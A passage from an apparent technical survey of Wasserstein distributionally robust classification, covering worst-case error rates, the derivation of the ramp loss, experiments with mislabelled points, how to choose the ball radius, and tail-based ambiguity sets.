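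$$L\,\big(\varepsilon+\sqrt{d\,\eta}\big),$$

where L is the steepest slope of the best classifier's loss and d is the number of features. For d = 100 and η = 1%, the second term is 1. It falls to about 0.1 if the data have thin, roughly Gaussian tails. For losses that depend on the data only through a few linear scores, a related bound uses the number of scores in place of d, which helps linear classifiers a great deal. By contrast, outliers can drive the excess loss of the ordinary Wasserstein method to infinity in simple regression problems.

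Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, object that this approach confuses corruption of the training data with later shifts in the test data. They model the two separately. An adversary may inspect the sample and replace a share η of it, and the task is to solve the order-1 Wasserstein problem around the clean distribution. For linear models with convex losses of bounded slope, their algorithm solves this problem with an error of order √η, regardless of the number of features d, given a sample size of roughly d/η. It replaces the averages of training inputs in the optimisation with estimates that tolerate outliers.

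Both guarantees concern average loss. Li and colleagues avoid the CTE because it amplifies outliers. Their conditions would still allow the excess hinge loss (ℓ − t)₊/α for a fixed t, but this loss is 1/α times as steep, so the error grows to order √η/α. At η = 1% and α = 5% that is 2, ignoring constants. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Outlier Resilience* (2025) instead lets the reference distribution change, subject to a penalty, so that the ball need not stretch to accommodate the outliers. The method is designed for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data.

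### What moving the points changes

A Wasserstein ball breaks the collapse into ERM, because a correctly classified point near the boundary can now become an error. Two classifiers with the same error rate on the sample can therefore have different worst cases. But the formula for the zero-one CTE holds under every distribution in the ball, so taking the largest value gives

$$\text{worst-case CTE}=\min\Big(1,\ \frac{\text{worst-case error rate}}{\alpha}\Big).$$

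The tail fraction still doesn't affect the ranking, except by creating ties at 1. The hinge calculation also carries over if the supremum over the ball and the minimum over t can be swapped. When the weights can be scaled freely, minimising the worst-case CTE gives either the same classifier as minimising the worst-case mean over the same ball or weights of zero. For α to have its own effect, the loss must have a different shape, as cross-entropy does, or the scale of the weights must be restricted.

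The Wasserstein ball partly solves the problem of the empty tail. For a linear classifier with zero hinge loss on every training point, the worst-case CTE over an order-1 ball is still ε‖w‖\*/α. Training therefore still favours perfect fits that keep the points far from the boundary. The worst-case mean would again give the same ranking. For a network, inputs near the training points can have large losses even when the points themselves have none. But if the network is flexible enough to fit those inputs too, the tail is empty again.

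Minimising the tail expectation doesn't protect against wrong labels, and the Wasserstein ball makes the problem worse. The adversary moves a mislabelled point further into the region where its recorded label is wrong, which increases its loss. Allowing the adversary to change labels doesn't help, because correcting a label that differs from the classifier's prediction would reduce the loss. Protection against wrong labels has to come from trimming or from a loss with an upper limit, such as the ramp loss, which is a hinge loss that stops rising for badly misclassified points.

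## Worst-case error rate and distance to the decision boundary

A loss with an upper limit also arises when the adversary attacks the error rate itself. Ho-Nguyen and Wright keep the zero-one loss, fix the labels, and solve

$$\min_{w,b}\ \sup_{Q:\ W_1(Q,\hat P_N)\le\varepsilon}\ Q\big[y(w\cdot x+b)\le 0\big],$$

where Q[·] is the probability of an error under the distribution Q. The inner value is the worst-case error rate. It depends on the training data only through the distance to misclassification of each point, d_i, which is how far the input must move before the classifier gets it wrong. For a linear classifier, d_i = max(0, m_i)/‖w‖\*, so a point that is already wrong has a distance of zero, however wrong it is.

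### The adversary's knapsack

The duality argument used for the hinge loss works here too, with a price λ per unit of distance. The adversary now gains 1 for an error and nothing otherwise. With a correctly classified point, it can either leave the point alone, for a gain of 0, or move it to the nearest misclassified input, for a gain of 1 − λd_i. Moving it any further costs more and gains nothing. This gives

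$$\text{worst-case error rate}=\min_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\max(0,\,1-\lambda d_i)\Big\}.$$

Ho-Nguyen and Wright take this formula from Blanchet and Murthy. It holds for nonlinear classifiers as well, provided that one can compute the distances.

On a finite sample, the formula is the dual of a simple allocation problem. Let v_i be the probability mass from point i that ends up misclassified. The adversary solves

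$$\max_{v}\ \sum_{i=1}^N v_i\quad\text{with}\quad 0\le v_i\le\frac1N,\quad \sum_{i=1}^N d_i v_i\le\varepsilon.$$

This is a fractional knapsack problem, in which one fills a bag of limited capacity with items that can be cut. Every unit of mass has the same value, and a unit from point i uses d_i of the capacity, so the best strategy is to start with the smallest d_i. Points that are already misclassified use none of the budget ε. The adversary then moves the nearest correctly classified point across the boundary, then the next nearest, until the budget runs out, usually with only part of the last point's mass moved.

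Consider ten equally likely points and two classifiers. Classifier A has one point at distance 0, three at 0.2 and six at 2. Classifier B has two at distance 0 and eight at 1. With a budget of ε = 0.1, moving A's three near points uses 3 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.06. The remaining 0.04 is enough to move a mass of 0.02 over a distance of 2, so A's worst-case error rate is 10% + 30% + 2% = 42%. For B, the whole budget is enough to move a mass of 0.1 over a distance of 1, so the worst-case error rate is 20% + 10% = 30%.

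| ε | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 20% |
| 0.025 | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| 0.06 | 40% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 42% | 30% |
| 0.34 | 54% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 70% |

A makes fewer errors than B on the sample, but its worst-case error rate rises five times as fast at first. An extra unit of budget moves 1/0.2 = 5 units of mass across the decision boundary for A and only 1 for B. (This rate is the optimal λ.) B has the lower worst-case error rate between ε = 0.025 and ε = 0.34. A is better again after that because, once its near points have crossed, its remaining points are twice as far from the boundary as B's.

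### The tail of the distances

The adversary always moves the cases closest to the boundary first, which suggests a connection with the CTE. Let D_α be the average of the smallest fraction α of distances, which is −CTE_α[−d] in the earlier notation. Pushing the nearest fraction α of cases across the boundary requires an average movement, over all cases, of αD_α. For ε > 0 and α below 1, the worst-case error rate is therefore at most α exactly when αD_α ≥ ε. Ho-Nguyen and Wright credit Xie with this result for samples and extend it to arbitrary distributions.

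Their main theorem applies it to training. Choose a fraction α and let

$$\varepsilon=\alpha\,\max_{w,b}\,D_\alpha(w,b).$$

If ε is positive and finite, the lowest achievable worst-case error rate at radius ε is α, and the classifiers that achieve it are exactly those with the largest D_α. These classifiers keep the fraction α of points nearest the boundary as far from it as possible on average.

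A classifier with the largest D_α has αD_α = ε, so its worst-case error rate is at most α. Suppose another classifier had a lower worst-case rate, α′. Moving a fraction α′ of its points across the decision boundary would require at least ε of transport, so moving the larger fraction α would require more than ε. But ε is by definition the most transport that moving a fraction α can require for any classifier, so no classifier has a worst-case error rate below α.

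If A and B are the only candidates, we can check the theorem by hand:

| ε | Lower worst-case error rate (= α) | D_α for A | D_α for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15% (A) | 0.067 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 30% (B) | 0.133 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 62% (A) | 0.806 | 0.677 |

At ε = 0.1, for instance, α is 30%, so D_α is the average of the three smallest distances, which are 0, 0.2 and 0.2 for A, and 0, 0 and 1 for B. In every row, the classifier with the lower worst-case error rate has the larger D_α.

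In the worst-case CTE of a loss, α and ε are separate settings. Here ε determines α, and one only learns α by solving the problem. Nobody can ask for protection of the nearest 5% at a radius of 0.1 if the optimal worst-case error rate at that radius is 30%. Increasing ε also increases α, so preparing for larger shifts means averaging over a larger share of the points. (Because of the zero-one collapse, taking a further CTE would not restore the choice of α.)

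The tail fraction has a lower and an upper limit. It can't be lower than the lowest error rate on the sample, since below that D_α is zero for every classifier. The upper limit comes from linear classifiers with w = 0, which predict the same label for every input. If labels are fixed, moving the inputs can't make such a classifier wrong on the class it predicts, so its distances for that class are infinite and its worst-case error rate is the share of the other class at every radius. The optimal worst-case error rate therefore never exceeds the share of the smaller class. In the ten-point example, a constant classifier has a worst-case error rate of at most 50%, so if it is among the candidates, A does not become optimal again at ε = 0.34.

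This is a serious problem for rare classes. Suppose 5% of patients have a disease, and a classifier misclassifies 1% of all patients. If the correctly classified patients nearest the boundary, who make up another 4% of all patients, are on average 0.5 away from it, a radius of 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02 raises the worst-case error rate to 5%. At any larger radius, a classifier that labels everyone healthy has a lower worst-case error rate. The worst-case error rate, like the ordinary error rate, counts a missed disease and a false alarm equally.

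### Small radii and the largest margin

Let η be the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest correctly classified point. When ε ≤ η/N, the adversary can move at most that point's probability mass across the boundary. It uses its whole budget on that point, so the worst-case error rate is the ordinary error rate plus ε/η.

Ho-Nguyen and Wright use this to identify the best classifier at small radii. Among the classifiers with the fewest errors on the sample, let γ\* be the largest achievable value of η. With equally weighted points and

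$$0<\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma^*}{N},$$

the minimiser of the worst-case error rate is the classifier that has the fewest errors and, among those, the largest η. Its worst-case error rate is the lowest error rate plus ε/γ\*. If the sample is linearly separable, this is the classical maximum-margin classifier. If it isn't, the theorem still applies, with the margin measured only on the points that the classifier gets right.

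The threshold γ\*/N comes from comparing the best classifier with one that makes one more error. Below this radius, the adversary can add less than 1/N to the best classifier's error rate, while the other classifier's error rate starts out 1/N higher. For A and B, the threshold is 0.2/10 = 0.02. At that radius, A's worst-case error rate is 20%, which is B's error rate before the adversary moves anything. A radius below the threshold is sufficient but not necessary for A to have the lower worst-case error rate, since A's remains lower until 0.025.

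The margin breaks ties between classifiers that make the same number of errors. Suppose a third classifier also makes one error, but its nearest correct point is only 0.1 from the boundary. At ε = 0.01, its worst-case error rate is 20%, compared with 15% for A. Ho-Nguyen and Wright also show that nearly optimal classifiers have nearly the largest margin, so a solver that stops slightly short of the optimum still returns a useful classifier.

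The range of radii is small in practice. With 1,000 points and γ\* = 0.2, the threshold is 0.0002. More data usually shrinks γ\* too, because points fill in the region near the boundary, and for most continuous distributions the margin is zero. The description in terms of D_α is therefore the relevant one at the radii people would choose to protect against a real shift.

### Where the ramp loss comes from

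For a linear classifier, we can substitute d_i = max(0, m_i)/‖w‖\* into the duality formula. Training then minimises

$$\lambda\varepsilon+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\max\Big(0,\ 1-\frac{\lambda\max(0,m_i)}{\|w\|_*}\Big)$$

over w, b and λ. Multiplying w and b by a positive number changes no distance, so we are free to choose their scale, and we choose it so that ‖w‖\* = λ. The fraction λ/‖w‖\* disappears, leaving

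$$\min_{w,b}\ \varepsilon\|w\|_*+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N R(m_i),\qquad R(m)=\min\{1,\ \max(0,1-m)\}.$$

R is the ramp loss, which is 1 for every misclassified point, falls linearly to 0 as the signed margin rises from 0 to 1, and stays at 0 after that. Ho-Nguyen and Wright show that the equivalence also holds for the constant classifiers with w = 0.

The scale of the weights now determines how close to the boundary a correctly classified point must be to have a positive loss. That distance is 1/‖w‖\*, which is roughly how far the adversary can move a point. For A at ε = 0.1, the best scale is ‖w‖\* = 0.5, so the distance is 2. The three near points have signed margins of 0.1 and losses of 0.9, the six far points have losses of 0, and the misclassified point has a loss of 1. The average loss is 0.37, and adding the penalty of 0.05 gives 0.42, as before.

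Earlier work used ramp losses with various slopes and corners to limit the influence of outliers. The derivation gives a reason for this particular shape and shows that the same loss, with a norm penalty, also protects against movement of the inputs. Because the loss is capped, changing the label of one training point changes its term in the duality formula by at most 1/N for any λ, so 20 wrong labels in a sample of 1,000 can change any classifier's worst-case error rate by at most two percentage points.

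Replacing R with the hinge loss gives the worst-case average hinge loss derived earlier. It is a convex upper bound on the worst-case error rate, but it can rank classifiers differently. Le and colleagues prove, for every order p, that the worst-case loss always ranks classifiers in the same order as the worst-case error rate only if the loss is a positive multiple of the zero-one loss, plus a constant for each label. For the hinge loss and cross-entropy, they construct cases in which a classifier with a worst-case error rate close to 100% has a lower worst-case loss than one with a worst-case error rate of zero.

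Such a reversal is easy to produce even when the inputs don't move. Suppose one classifier is wrong on 99% of points, with signed margins of −0.01, and right on the rest with very large margins, while another is right on all of them with margins of 0.001. Mean cross-entropy is 0.691 for the first and 0.693 for the second. Le and colleagues, who allow arbitrary scoring functions, cite a related result for linear classifiers on a fixed distribution. Ben-David and colleagues (2012) showed that minimising a convex surrogate can give an error rate near 100% even when another linear classifier has one near zero. The ramp formula avoids the problem because the ramp loss comes from taking the exact worst case of the zero-one loss and then optimising the scale of the weights, rather than from replacing the zero-one loss before taking the worst case.

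### Can an optimiser find the minimum?

The exact problem is non-convex. The ramp loss is 1 at a signed margin of −1 and 0 at a margin of 1, so the average is 0.5, but at the midpoint, a margin of 0, the loss is 1. A convex function's value at the midpoint can't exceed the average of its values at the two ends. The objective may therefore have local minima that are not global, and where an optimiser stops can depend on where it starts.

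One can write the problem as a mixed-integer program, with a binary variable for each training point, and solve it to guaranteed optimality, but this becomes impractical for large samples. Ho-Nguyen and Wright instead smooth the corners of the ramp and replace the penalty ε‖w‖ with ½ε̄‖w‖², using the Euclidean norm. They prove that, for the unsmoothed ramp, a well-behaved local minimum of the original problem with non-zero weights is also a local minimum of the squared-penalty version when ε̄ = ε/‖w‖. Someone who sets ε̄ directly therefore learns the corresponding radius, ε̄‖w‖, only after training.

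They also prove that, under strong assumptions, the objective has no bad local minima. The inputs must have a density that is unchanged by any rotation about the origin, such as a normal distribution with equal variances and no correlations. The labels must be exactly the sign of w°·x for some fixed true weights w°. The classifier has no intercept, the penalty is the squared one, and the objective uses the true distribution, not a sample. Then the objective has exactly one non-zero stationary point, where its slope is zero, and the weights there are a positive multiple of w°. Zero weights are not a local minimum, because the objective falls from zero towards w°.

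The argument uses the symmetry of the inputs. At a stationary point, the gradient of the penalty, which points along w, equals the negative gradient of the loss. Only points with signed margins between 0 and 1 contribute to the loss gradient, and each contributes to its negative in the direction of y times the input. If w and w° point in different directions, part of the region containing these points is symmetric about w, and its total contribution is along w. The rest of the region adds a component to one side of w, which the penalty can't balance. A stationary w must therefore point the same way as w°.

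Samples are a different matter, so Ho-Nguyen and Wright tested how much data one needs before the local minima disappear. They drew inputs from three distributions and labelled each input by the sign of its first feature. For each sample size they generated ten datasets and started the optimiser from 20 random points on each. The smallest sample sizes at which all 20 runs agreed on every dataset were:

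| Input distribution | 5 features | 10 features | 20 features | 40 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, equal variances | 800 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| Normal, unequal variances | 1,600 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 6,400 |
| Laplace | 1,600 | 1,600 | 6,400 | 12,800 |

The experiments used only sizes that double from 100, so the figures are rough. The required size grows about linearly with the number of features, which is manageable. The good behaviour extends somewhat beyond the theorem, since it also occurs for the normal distribution with unequal variances, which isn't spherically symmetric. But agreement between 20 runs doesn't prove that no other minimum exists, and all of these datasets are perfectly separable.

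### Experiments with mislabelled points

The published experiments then add mislabeled points far from the boundary. With ten features and 10,000 training points, Ho-Nguyen and Wright selected 10%, 20% or 30% of the points at random. Among these, they changed the label of every point with a positive first feature x₁ from +1 to −1 and replaced x₁ with 2x₁ + 1, which moves the point deeper into the wrong side. This altered about 5%, 10% and 15% of the sample. They trained one classifier with the smoothed ramp loss and one with a smoothed hinge loss, both with ε̄ = 0.1, and tested them on 100,000 clean points. They repeated this 20 times for each of the three distributions.

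In their plots, the hinge classifier's test error rises steeply as the share of altered points grows, while the ramp classifier's is much more stable. They also plot D_α on the test points for a range of α. The ramp curve is never below the hinge curve, and the gap widens with more wrong labels. So for every fraction plotted, the nearest test points were at least as far from the boundary with the ramp classifier as with the hinge classifier.

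An earlier version of the paper gives numbers for similar tests, with ten features drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, 10,000 training points and ε̄ = 0.05. The measure is the angle between the learned boundary and the true one, converted here from sines to degrees. With labels flipped at random, and averaging over ten datasets, the angles were:

| Labels flipped | Ramp loss | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
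| 0% | 1.6° | 2.5° |
| 10% | 1.7° | 3.8° |
| 20% | 2.5° | 4.4° |
| 30% | 3.6° | 7.1° |
| 40% | 5.7° | 7.1° |

The ramp loss did better at every level, but the hinge loss didn't fail badly, since an angle of 7.1° produces errors on only about 3% of clean inputs. Random flips are fairly harmless because they pull the boundary in all directions. Ho-Nguyen and Wright argue informally that, for the ramp loss with symmetric inputs, the objective is a weighted mixture of two clean problems whose true weight vectors are opposite, and the correct problem has the larger share as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong.

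Wrong labels do more damage when they all push the boundary in the same direction. In another test from the earlier version, a share of the points had their first feature set to −10 and their label to +1. The true boundary misclassifies exactly these altered points, so the fewest training errors one can hope for is about 1,000, 2,000 or 3,000, depending on the share.

| Planted points | Errors with ramp loss | Errors with hinge loss |
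|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,052 | 1,471 |
| 2,000 | 2,067 or 2,072 | 3,043 |
| 3,000 | 3,057 | 3,511 |

With 2,000 planted points, the optimiser found two local minima for the ramp loss. Near the true boundary, each planted point has a ramp loss of 1 and a hinge loss of about 10, so minimising the hinge loss shifts the boundary to reduce those large losses. With 3,000 planted points, the hinge classifier seems to predict +1 for nearly every point, since it makes 3,511 errors on the 7,000 untouched points and about 3,500 of them have the label −1.

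Ho-Nguyen and Wright call these results a "proof of concept", which is fair. The true boundary is always linear, and both losses use the same ε̄, although the hinge loss may well do best with a different value. The mislabelled points are also far from the boundary, which is the case that suits a capped loss best. Mislabelled points near the boundary would be a harder test, because a small shift of the boundary moves them onto the sloped part of the ramp loss.

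### Counting the points within ε

For classification errors, adversarial training usually minimizes the share of training points with d_i ≤ ε, which is the worst-case error rate over an order-∞ ball. This share is never higher than the order-1 rate, because pushing all of these points across the boundary moves the training points by at most ε on average, which the order-1 ball allows.

The two objectives can still disagree about which classifier is better. For a general order p, Le and colleagues replace the budget constraint in the knapsack with a limit of ε^p on the sum of d_i^p v_i. At ε = 0.1, A and B compare as follows:

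| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 42% | 30% |
| p = 2 | 35% | 21% |
| p = ∞ | 10% | 20% |

A looks better when each input has a separate limit of 0.1, because its three near points, at distance 0.2, are out of reach. Those points become A's main weakness under a shared budget. At ε = 0.2, A's count jumps to 40%, while B's stays at 20% until ε reaches 1.

Another drawback of the count is that it does not measure how far points lie beyond ε. If the data are separable with a largest margin of γ\* > ε, every classifier with a margin above ε scores zero, and which one is found depends on the algorithm. Ho-Nguyen and Wright cite results showing that gradient descent on a convex approximation reaches a margin of ε, but needs more iterations as ε approaches γ\*. The minimiser of the order-1 objective is the maximum-margin classifier at any radius below γ\*/N, but finding it requires solving the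 non-convex problem.

Neither objective is easy to optimise exactly. *Wasserstein Robust Classification with Fairness Constraints* minimises the order-∞ rate for linear classifiers, subject to a limit on unfairness. The resulting program also has binary variables, and the paper gives a hinge-loss version for larger datasets.

The better choice depends on the threat. The count fits an attacker who alters images one at a time and must keep each change too small to notice, because a smaller change to one image doesn't allow a larger change to another. A shared budget fits better when a few cases may change a lot while most stay the same, such as when an instrument occasionally gives a wildly wrong reading. Maximising the average distance would avoid choosing a radius, but A beats B on that measure by 1.26 to 0.8, despite A's three fragile points. Ho-Nguyen and Wright note that people rarely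 use this criterion, because Fawzi and colleagues found that a lower error rate tends to go with a smaller average distance.

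## Choosing the radius of the ball

The right ε depends on what the ball is for. It may have to cover sampling error, the distance between P̂_N and the distribution P that produced the data. It may also have to cover a real change, from P to some other distribution P′ that the classifier meets after training. Wasserstein distances obey the triangle inequality, so

$$W_p(P',\hat P_N)\ \le\ W_p(P,\hat P_N)+W_p(P',P),$$

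and a radius that covers both is the sum of two parts. The first part shrinks as the sample grows. The second doesn't, because another million scans from the old scanner say nothing about the new one. Someone who sets ε by a formula for sampling error therefore has almost no protection against a shift once the sample is large.

### Containing the true distribution

Kuhn and colleagues interpret ε as the largest estimation error against which one wants protection. If P is within ε of the sample, it belongs to the ball, and the worst case can't be lower than the value at P:

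$$\mathrm{CTE}_\alpha^{P}[\ell]\ \le\ \sup_{Q:\ W_p(Q,\hat P_N)\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{CTE}_\alpha^{Q}[\ell].$$

The guarantee holds for every loss and every classifier at once, including the classifier that training selects. If the ball contains P with probability 95%, the guarantee holds with probability at least 95%. A larger ε makes the guarantee more likely to hold but less informative. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) adds that the bound can hold and still be high if none of the candidate models fits the data well.

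The difficulty is that ε has to be large when the input has many dimensions. With n input dimensions and a sample of size N, the order-1 Wasserstein distance between P and the sample shrinks like N^(−1/max(2,n)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, increasing the sample from 10,000 to a million reduces the radius from 0.01 to 0.001 for n = 2, but only from 0.83 to 0.76 for n = 50. Halving the radius for n = 50 takes 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) times as much data.

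The rate is slow because turning P into P̂_N requires moving every piece of mass at least as far as the nearest training point. Spheres of radius r around N points have a total volume proportional to Nrⁿ, so they can cover half of a fixed region only if r is at least of order N^(−1/n). Kuhn and colleagues cite a proof that no distribution on N points approaches P at a faster rate, however the points are chosen.

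Containment is even harder when the labels are fixed, because P lies outside the ball at every radius unless the sample has exactly the true class proportions.

### Guarantees without containment

The inequality above can hold even if P is outside the ball, because it only requires that the worst case be at least as large as the true value for the classifiers under consideration. Wu and colleagues describe three earlier lines of work that use this fact to obtain a radius of order N^(−1/2), all for average loss.

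Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues use the equivalence between the ball and a norm penalty, so they need p = 1, a linear rule and a convex loss of bounded slope. Gao (2022) doesn't need a linear rule but covers only p = 1 and p = 2. Blanchet and colleagues choose the radius to obtain a confidence region for the best weights. Their guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples, while the other two hold at any sample size.

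Wu and colleagues extend the N^(−1/2) rate to the CTE and other risk measures, for linear rules. They again work with the distribution of signed margins, which is easy to estimate however many features there are. The ball need only contain P as seen through the weights w. (This also removes the problem with class proportions, because only the distribution of the margins has to match.)

Their first theorem assumes that the inputs have light tails, in the sense that exp(‖x‖^a) has a finite mean for some a > p, and that the dual norm of the allowed weights stays between two positive limits, L and U. For any one fixed classifier, the guarantee then holds with probability at least 1 − δ at radius

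$$\varepsilon=\frac1L\sqrt{\frac{\ln(c_1/\delta)}{c_2N}},$$

once N is large enough for the square root to be at most 1. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on U, p and the tails of the inputs. They don't involve n directly, although ‖x‖ usually grows with the number of features.

Wu and colleagues apply this result to the trained classifier as well, but a bound for each fixed classifier doesn't automatically cover one chosen after looking at the data. Their later theorem does, because it holds for all allowed weights at once. It replaces the set of weights by a fine grid and requires the guarantee at every grid point. It also assumes that small changes in the loss cause small changes in the risk measure, which is true of the CTE, since the CTE changes by at most 1/α times the average change in the loss. The radius grows to order √(n ln N/N), and the bound gains a residual of order 1/(αN). The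 dimension is back, but under a square root instead of in the exponent:

| Sample size | Containment, n = 2 | Containment, n = 50 | Linear rules, n = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.76 | 0.028 |

The last column takes U = 1 and sets the unknown constants to 1, so only the change from row to row means anything.

Wu and colleagues state the N^(−1/2) rate for every order p, which is too optimistic for the Wasserstein distance between the sample and true distributions. Suppose half of all signed margins are 1 and half are 3. The sample share of each value is typically off by 0.5/√N, and moving that much mass by 2 units gives an order-1 distance proportional to N^(−1/2) but an order-2 distance proportional to N^(−1/4). An order-2 radius proportional to N^(−1/2) is still enough for the CTE of the negative margin at a fixed α, because an order-2 ball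 of radius ε/√α raises this CTE as much as an order-1 ball of radius ε does.

None of these theorems gives a numerical value for ε, because their constants depend on the unknown distribution. But they show that an ε chosen to account for sampling error should fall by about half when the sample size quadruples.

### Allowing for a shift

Liu and colleagues prove a bound on a model's excess loss, the gap between its average loss and the lowest achievable one, when the data distribution changes from P to P′. If P′ is within ε of P, the excess loss is at most the model's excess worst-case loss plus 4εS, where S is the steepest slope of the loss. For the neural networks they study, the first term shrinks at least as fast as N^(−s/(2n+3s)), up to a logarithmic factor, where s measures the smoothness of the function to be learned. With s = 1, this rate is N^(−1/7) for n = 2 and N^(−1/103) for n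 = 50. The second term doesn't shrink as N grows, and the right ε can't be determined from the data, however much there is.

One way to set ε is to measure past shifts, such as the distance between two hospitals' data or between last year's data and this year's. This is unreliable in high dimensions, because two samples from the same hospital are also far apart. A fair comparison requires subtracting, or at least reporting, the distance between two random halves of one hospital's data.

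For a linear classifier, comparing signed margins is easier. On the number line, the order-1 Wasserstein distance between two samples of equal size is the average gap between their sorted values. If the margins are 0.2, 0.9, 1.4 and 2.1 at one hospital and −0.1, 0.5, 1.3 and 1.7 at another, the average gap is 0.3. With ‖w‖\* = 2, the inputs must have moved by at least 0.3/2 = 0.15 on average. This comparison needs labels from both hospitals. It only detects movement that changes the margins under this w, so one has to repeat it after retraining with a new ε.

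Domain knowledge sometimes gives the radius directly. If an instrument's data sheet lists a maximum error, that error is ε for p = ∞. A root-mean-square error gives ε for p = 2, and an average absolute error gives it for p = 1. These errors can be used as ε only if the distance between inputs is in the same units as the data sheet.

The usual method is cross-validation, which trains on part of the data with several values of ε and keeps the value with the lowest loss on the rest. This is reasonable for sampling error, but it can't detect a shift that is absent from the data, because the held-out part comes from the same distribution as the training part. If two hospitals have identical records but one will replace its scanner next month, cross-validation selects the same ε for both. The earlier classifier A would have a lower held-out error than B, even though A makes twice as many errors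 as B if the new scanner moves every input 0.2 towards the boundary.

Holding out a whole hospital, or the most recent months, is a better test because it shows how well the classifier performs under shifts like those between the existing hospitals. But five hospitals provide only five examples of a shift, and the tail of each held-out set contains few cases. Choosing a radius to cover the largest imaginable shift lowers average accuracy.

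### The radius and the tail fraction

For a linear classifier, the ball adds ε‖w‖\*α^(−1/p) to the CTE of the negative margin. With ε = 0.05 and ‖w‖\* = 1, the added penalty is:

| Tail fraction α | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

A sensor that drifts by 0.05 for everyone raises this CTE by at most 0.05 at any α. For such a shift, the order-1 penalty at α = 0.01 is a hundred times too large. Reducing ε to 0.0005 would lower the penalty to 0.05, but the ball may then be too small to cover sampling error. Ignoring constants, N^(−1/2) only falls to 0.0005 at four million observations.

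Deo studies what happens as α shrinks further with ε fixed, for a ball around the distribution of the loss itself. Suppose the loss has a heavy tail, with P(L > x) falling like x^(−γ) for some γ larger than p. The true CTE then grows like α^(−1/γ), and the worst case grows like α^(−1/p), which is roughly the true CTE raised to the power γ/p. For light tails, such as exponential or normal ones, the true CTE grows only like a power of log(1/α), so the worst case outgrows every fixed power of it. Two simple distributions show the scale:

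| α | True CTE, P(L > x) = x⁻³ | True CTE, P(L > x) = e⁻ˣ | Penalty, p = 1 | Penalty, p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.0 | 5.6 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 0.0001 | 32 | 10.2 | 500 | 5 |

With ε again set to 0.05, α = 0.0001 and p = 1, nearly all of the worst-case value comes from the ball rather than the loss distribution.

Divergence balls also inflate the tail. For the χ² divergence, which averages the squared change in density, Deo finds that the worst case grows like the square of the true CTE under heavy tails. Under light tails, it is larger than the true CTE by a constant factor (2 for exponential losses). With a KL ball, the worst case can be infinite if the tail is heavy. One could shrink the radius along with α, but the right rate depends on the tail, which is the hardest part of the distribution to estimate from data.

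### A set that follows the tail

Deo's alternative changes both the centre of the set and the measure of distance. The centre keeps the sample up to a threshold v that a larger fraction α₀ of losses exceeds, so that enough data lie beyond it. Above v, the sample gives way to a smooth tail from extreme value theory:

$$P(L>x)=\alpha_0\Big(\frac{x}{v}\Big)^{-\gamma}\ \text{(heavy)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad P(L>x)=\alpha_0^{(x/v)^{\gamma}}\ \text{(light)}.$$

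The exponent γ is estimated from the losses near and beyond v. For heavy tails, the estimate is one over the average of ln(L/v) among losses above v. Deo places a divergence ball around this centre that penalises a density ratio r by e^(r−1) − r. Because the penalty rises exponentially, a distribution with a heavier tail than the centre falls outside the ball. Deo proves that the worst-case CTE then grows at the same rate as the true one. Their ratio tends to 1 for light tails, and the ratio of their logarithms tends to 1 for heavy tails. Both results hold across a range of radii and thresholds.

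The simulations mostly compare this set with χ² balls. With the true distribution known and α = 0.01, the worst-case CTE as a multiple of the true CTE was:

| | Heavy tail | Light tail |
|---|---|---|
| Deo's set | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| χ² ball, same centre | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| χ² ball, normal distribution as centre | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The last row shows that the centre matters as much as the ball. When Deo estimated everything from samples of 500, the worst-case CTE over the new set was at least the true CTE in more than 95% of 100 repetitions for every α tested.

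In one simulation, Deo replaced 10% of the heavy-tailed losses with draws from a different distribution and compared Deo's new ambiguity set with an order-1 Wasserstein ball around the sample. The new set covered the true CTE in 87% to 93% of repetitions, and the Wasserstein ball in only 60% to 70%. A sample of 500 often lacks the largest losses, so the worst-case CTE over a ball around it can be too low rather than inflated, even though the same radius would be far too large as α goes to zero. Both sets had a radius of 0.05, but one radius is a divergence and the other a distance, so the comparison is little evidence of which kind of set is better.

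Deo computed the worst-case CTE at α = 0.03 from 30 windows of 200 claims each, using Danish fire insurance data from the 1980s. In 26 windows, it was at least the CTE of the full dataset and below the worst case over the χ² ball. Successive windows share 140 claims, so the 30 tests are far from independent. For about 20 years of daily returns on 48 industry portfolios, the worst case was at least the full-sample CTE in 27 of 30 windows, and its overestimation was 30% to 50% smaller than with the χ² ball.

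The new set suits an insurer calculating reserves. It is less suited to training a classifier, because it doesn't allow the inputs to change, and its centre depends on the distribution of losses, which shifts whenever the weights change.

### Fixing the loss instead of the radius

Robust satisficing, which Long, Sim and Zhou introduced in 2023, avoids choosing a radius. The user names an acceptable loss τ, and training minimises the fragility k, the rate at which the loss may exceed τ as the data move away from the sample:

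$$\min_{w,b,\,k\ge0}\ k\quad\text{with}\quad \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\ \le\ \tau+k\,W_1(Q,\hat P_N)\ \ \text{for every } Q.$$

A ball gives no guarantee for distributions outside it. Here the guarantee covers every distribution but weakens with distance.

For a linear classifier with hinge loss and fixed labels, the condition holds exactly when the mean loss on the sample is at most τ and k is at least ‖w‖\*. Training therefore minimizes the norm of the weights subject to the target on mean loss. This is the norm penalty in constrained form. Cui and colleagues cite a proof that the satisficing and ball formulations are equivalent under certain conditions.

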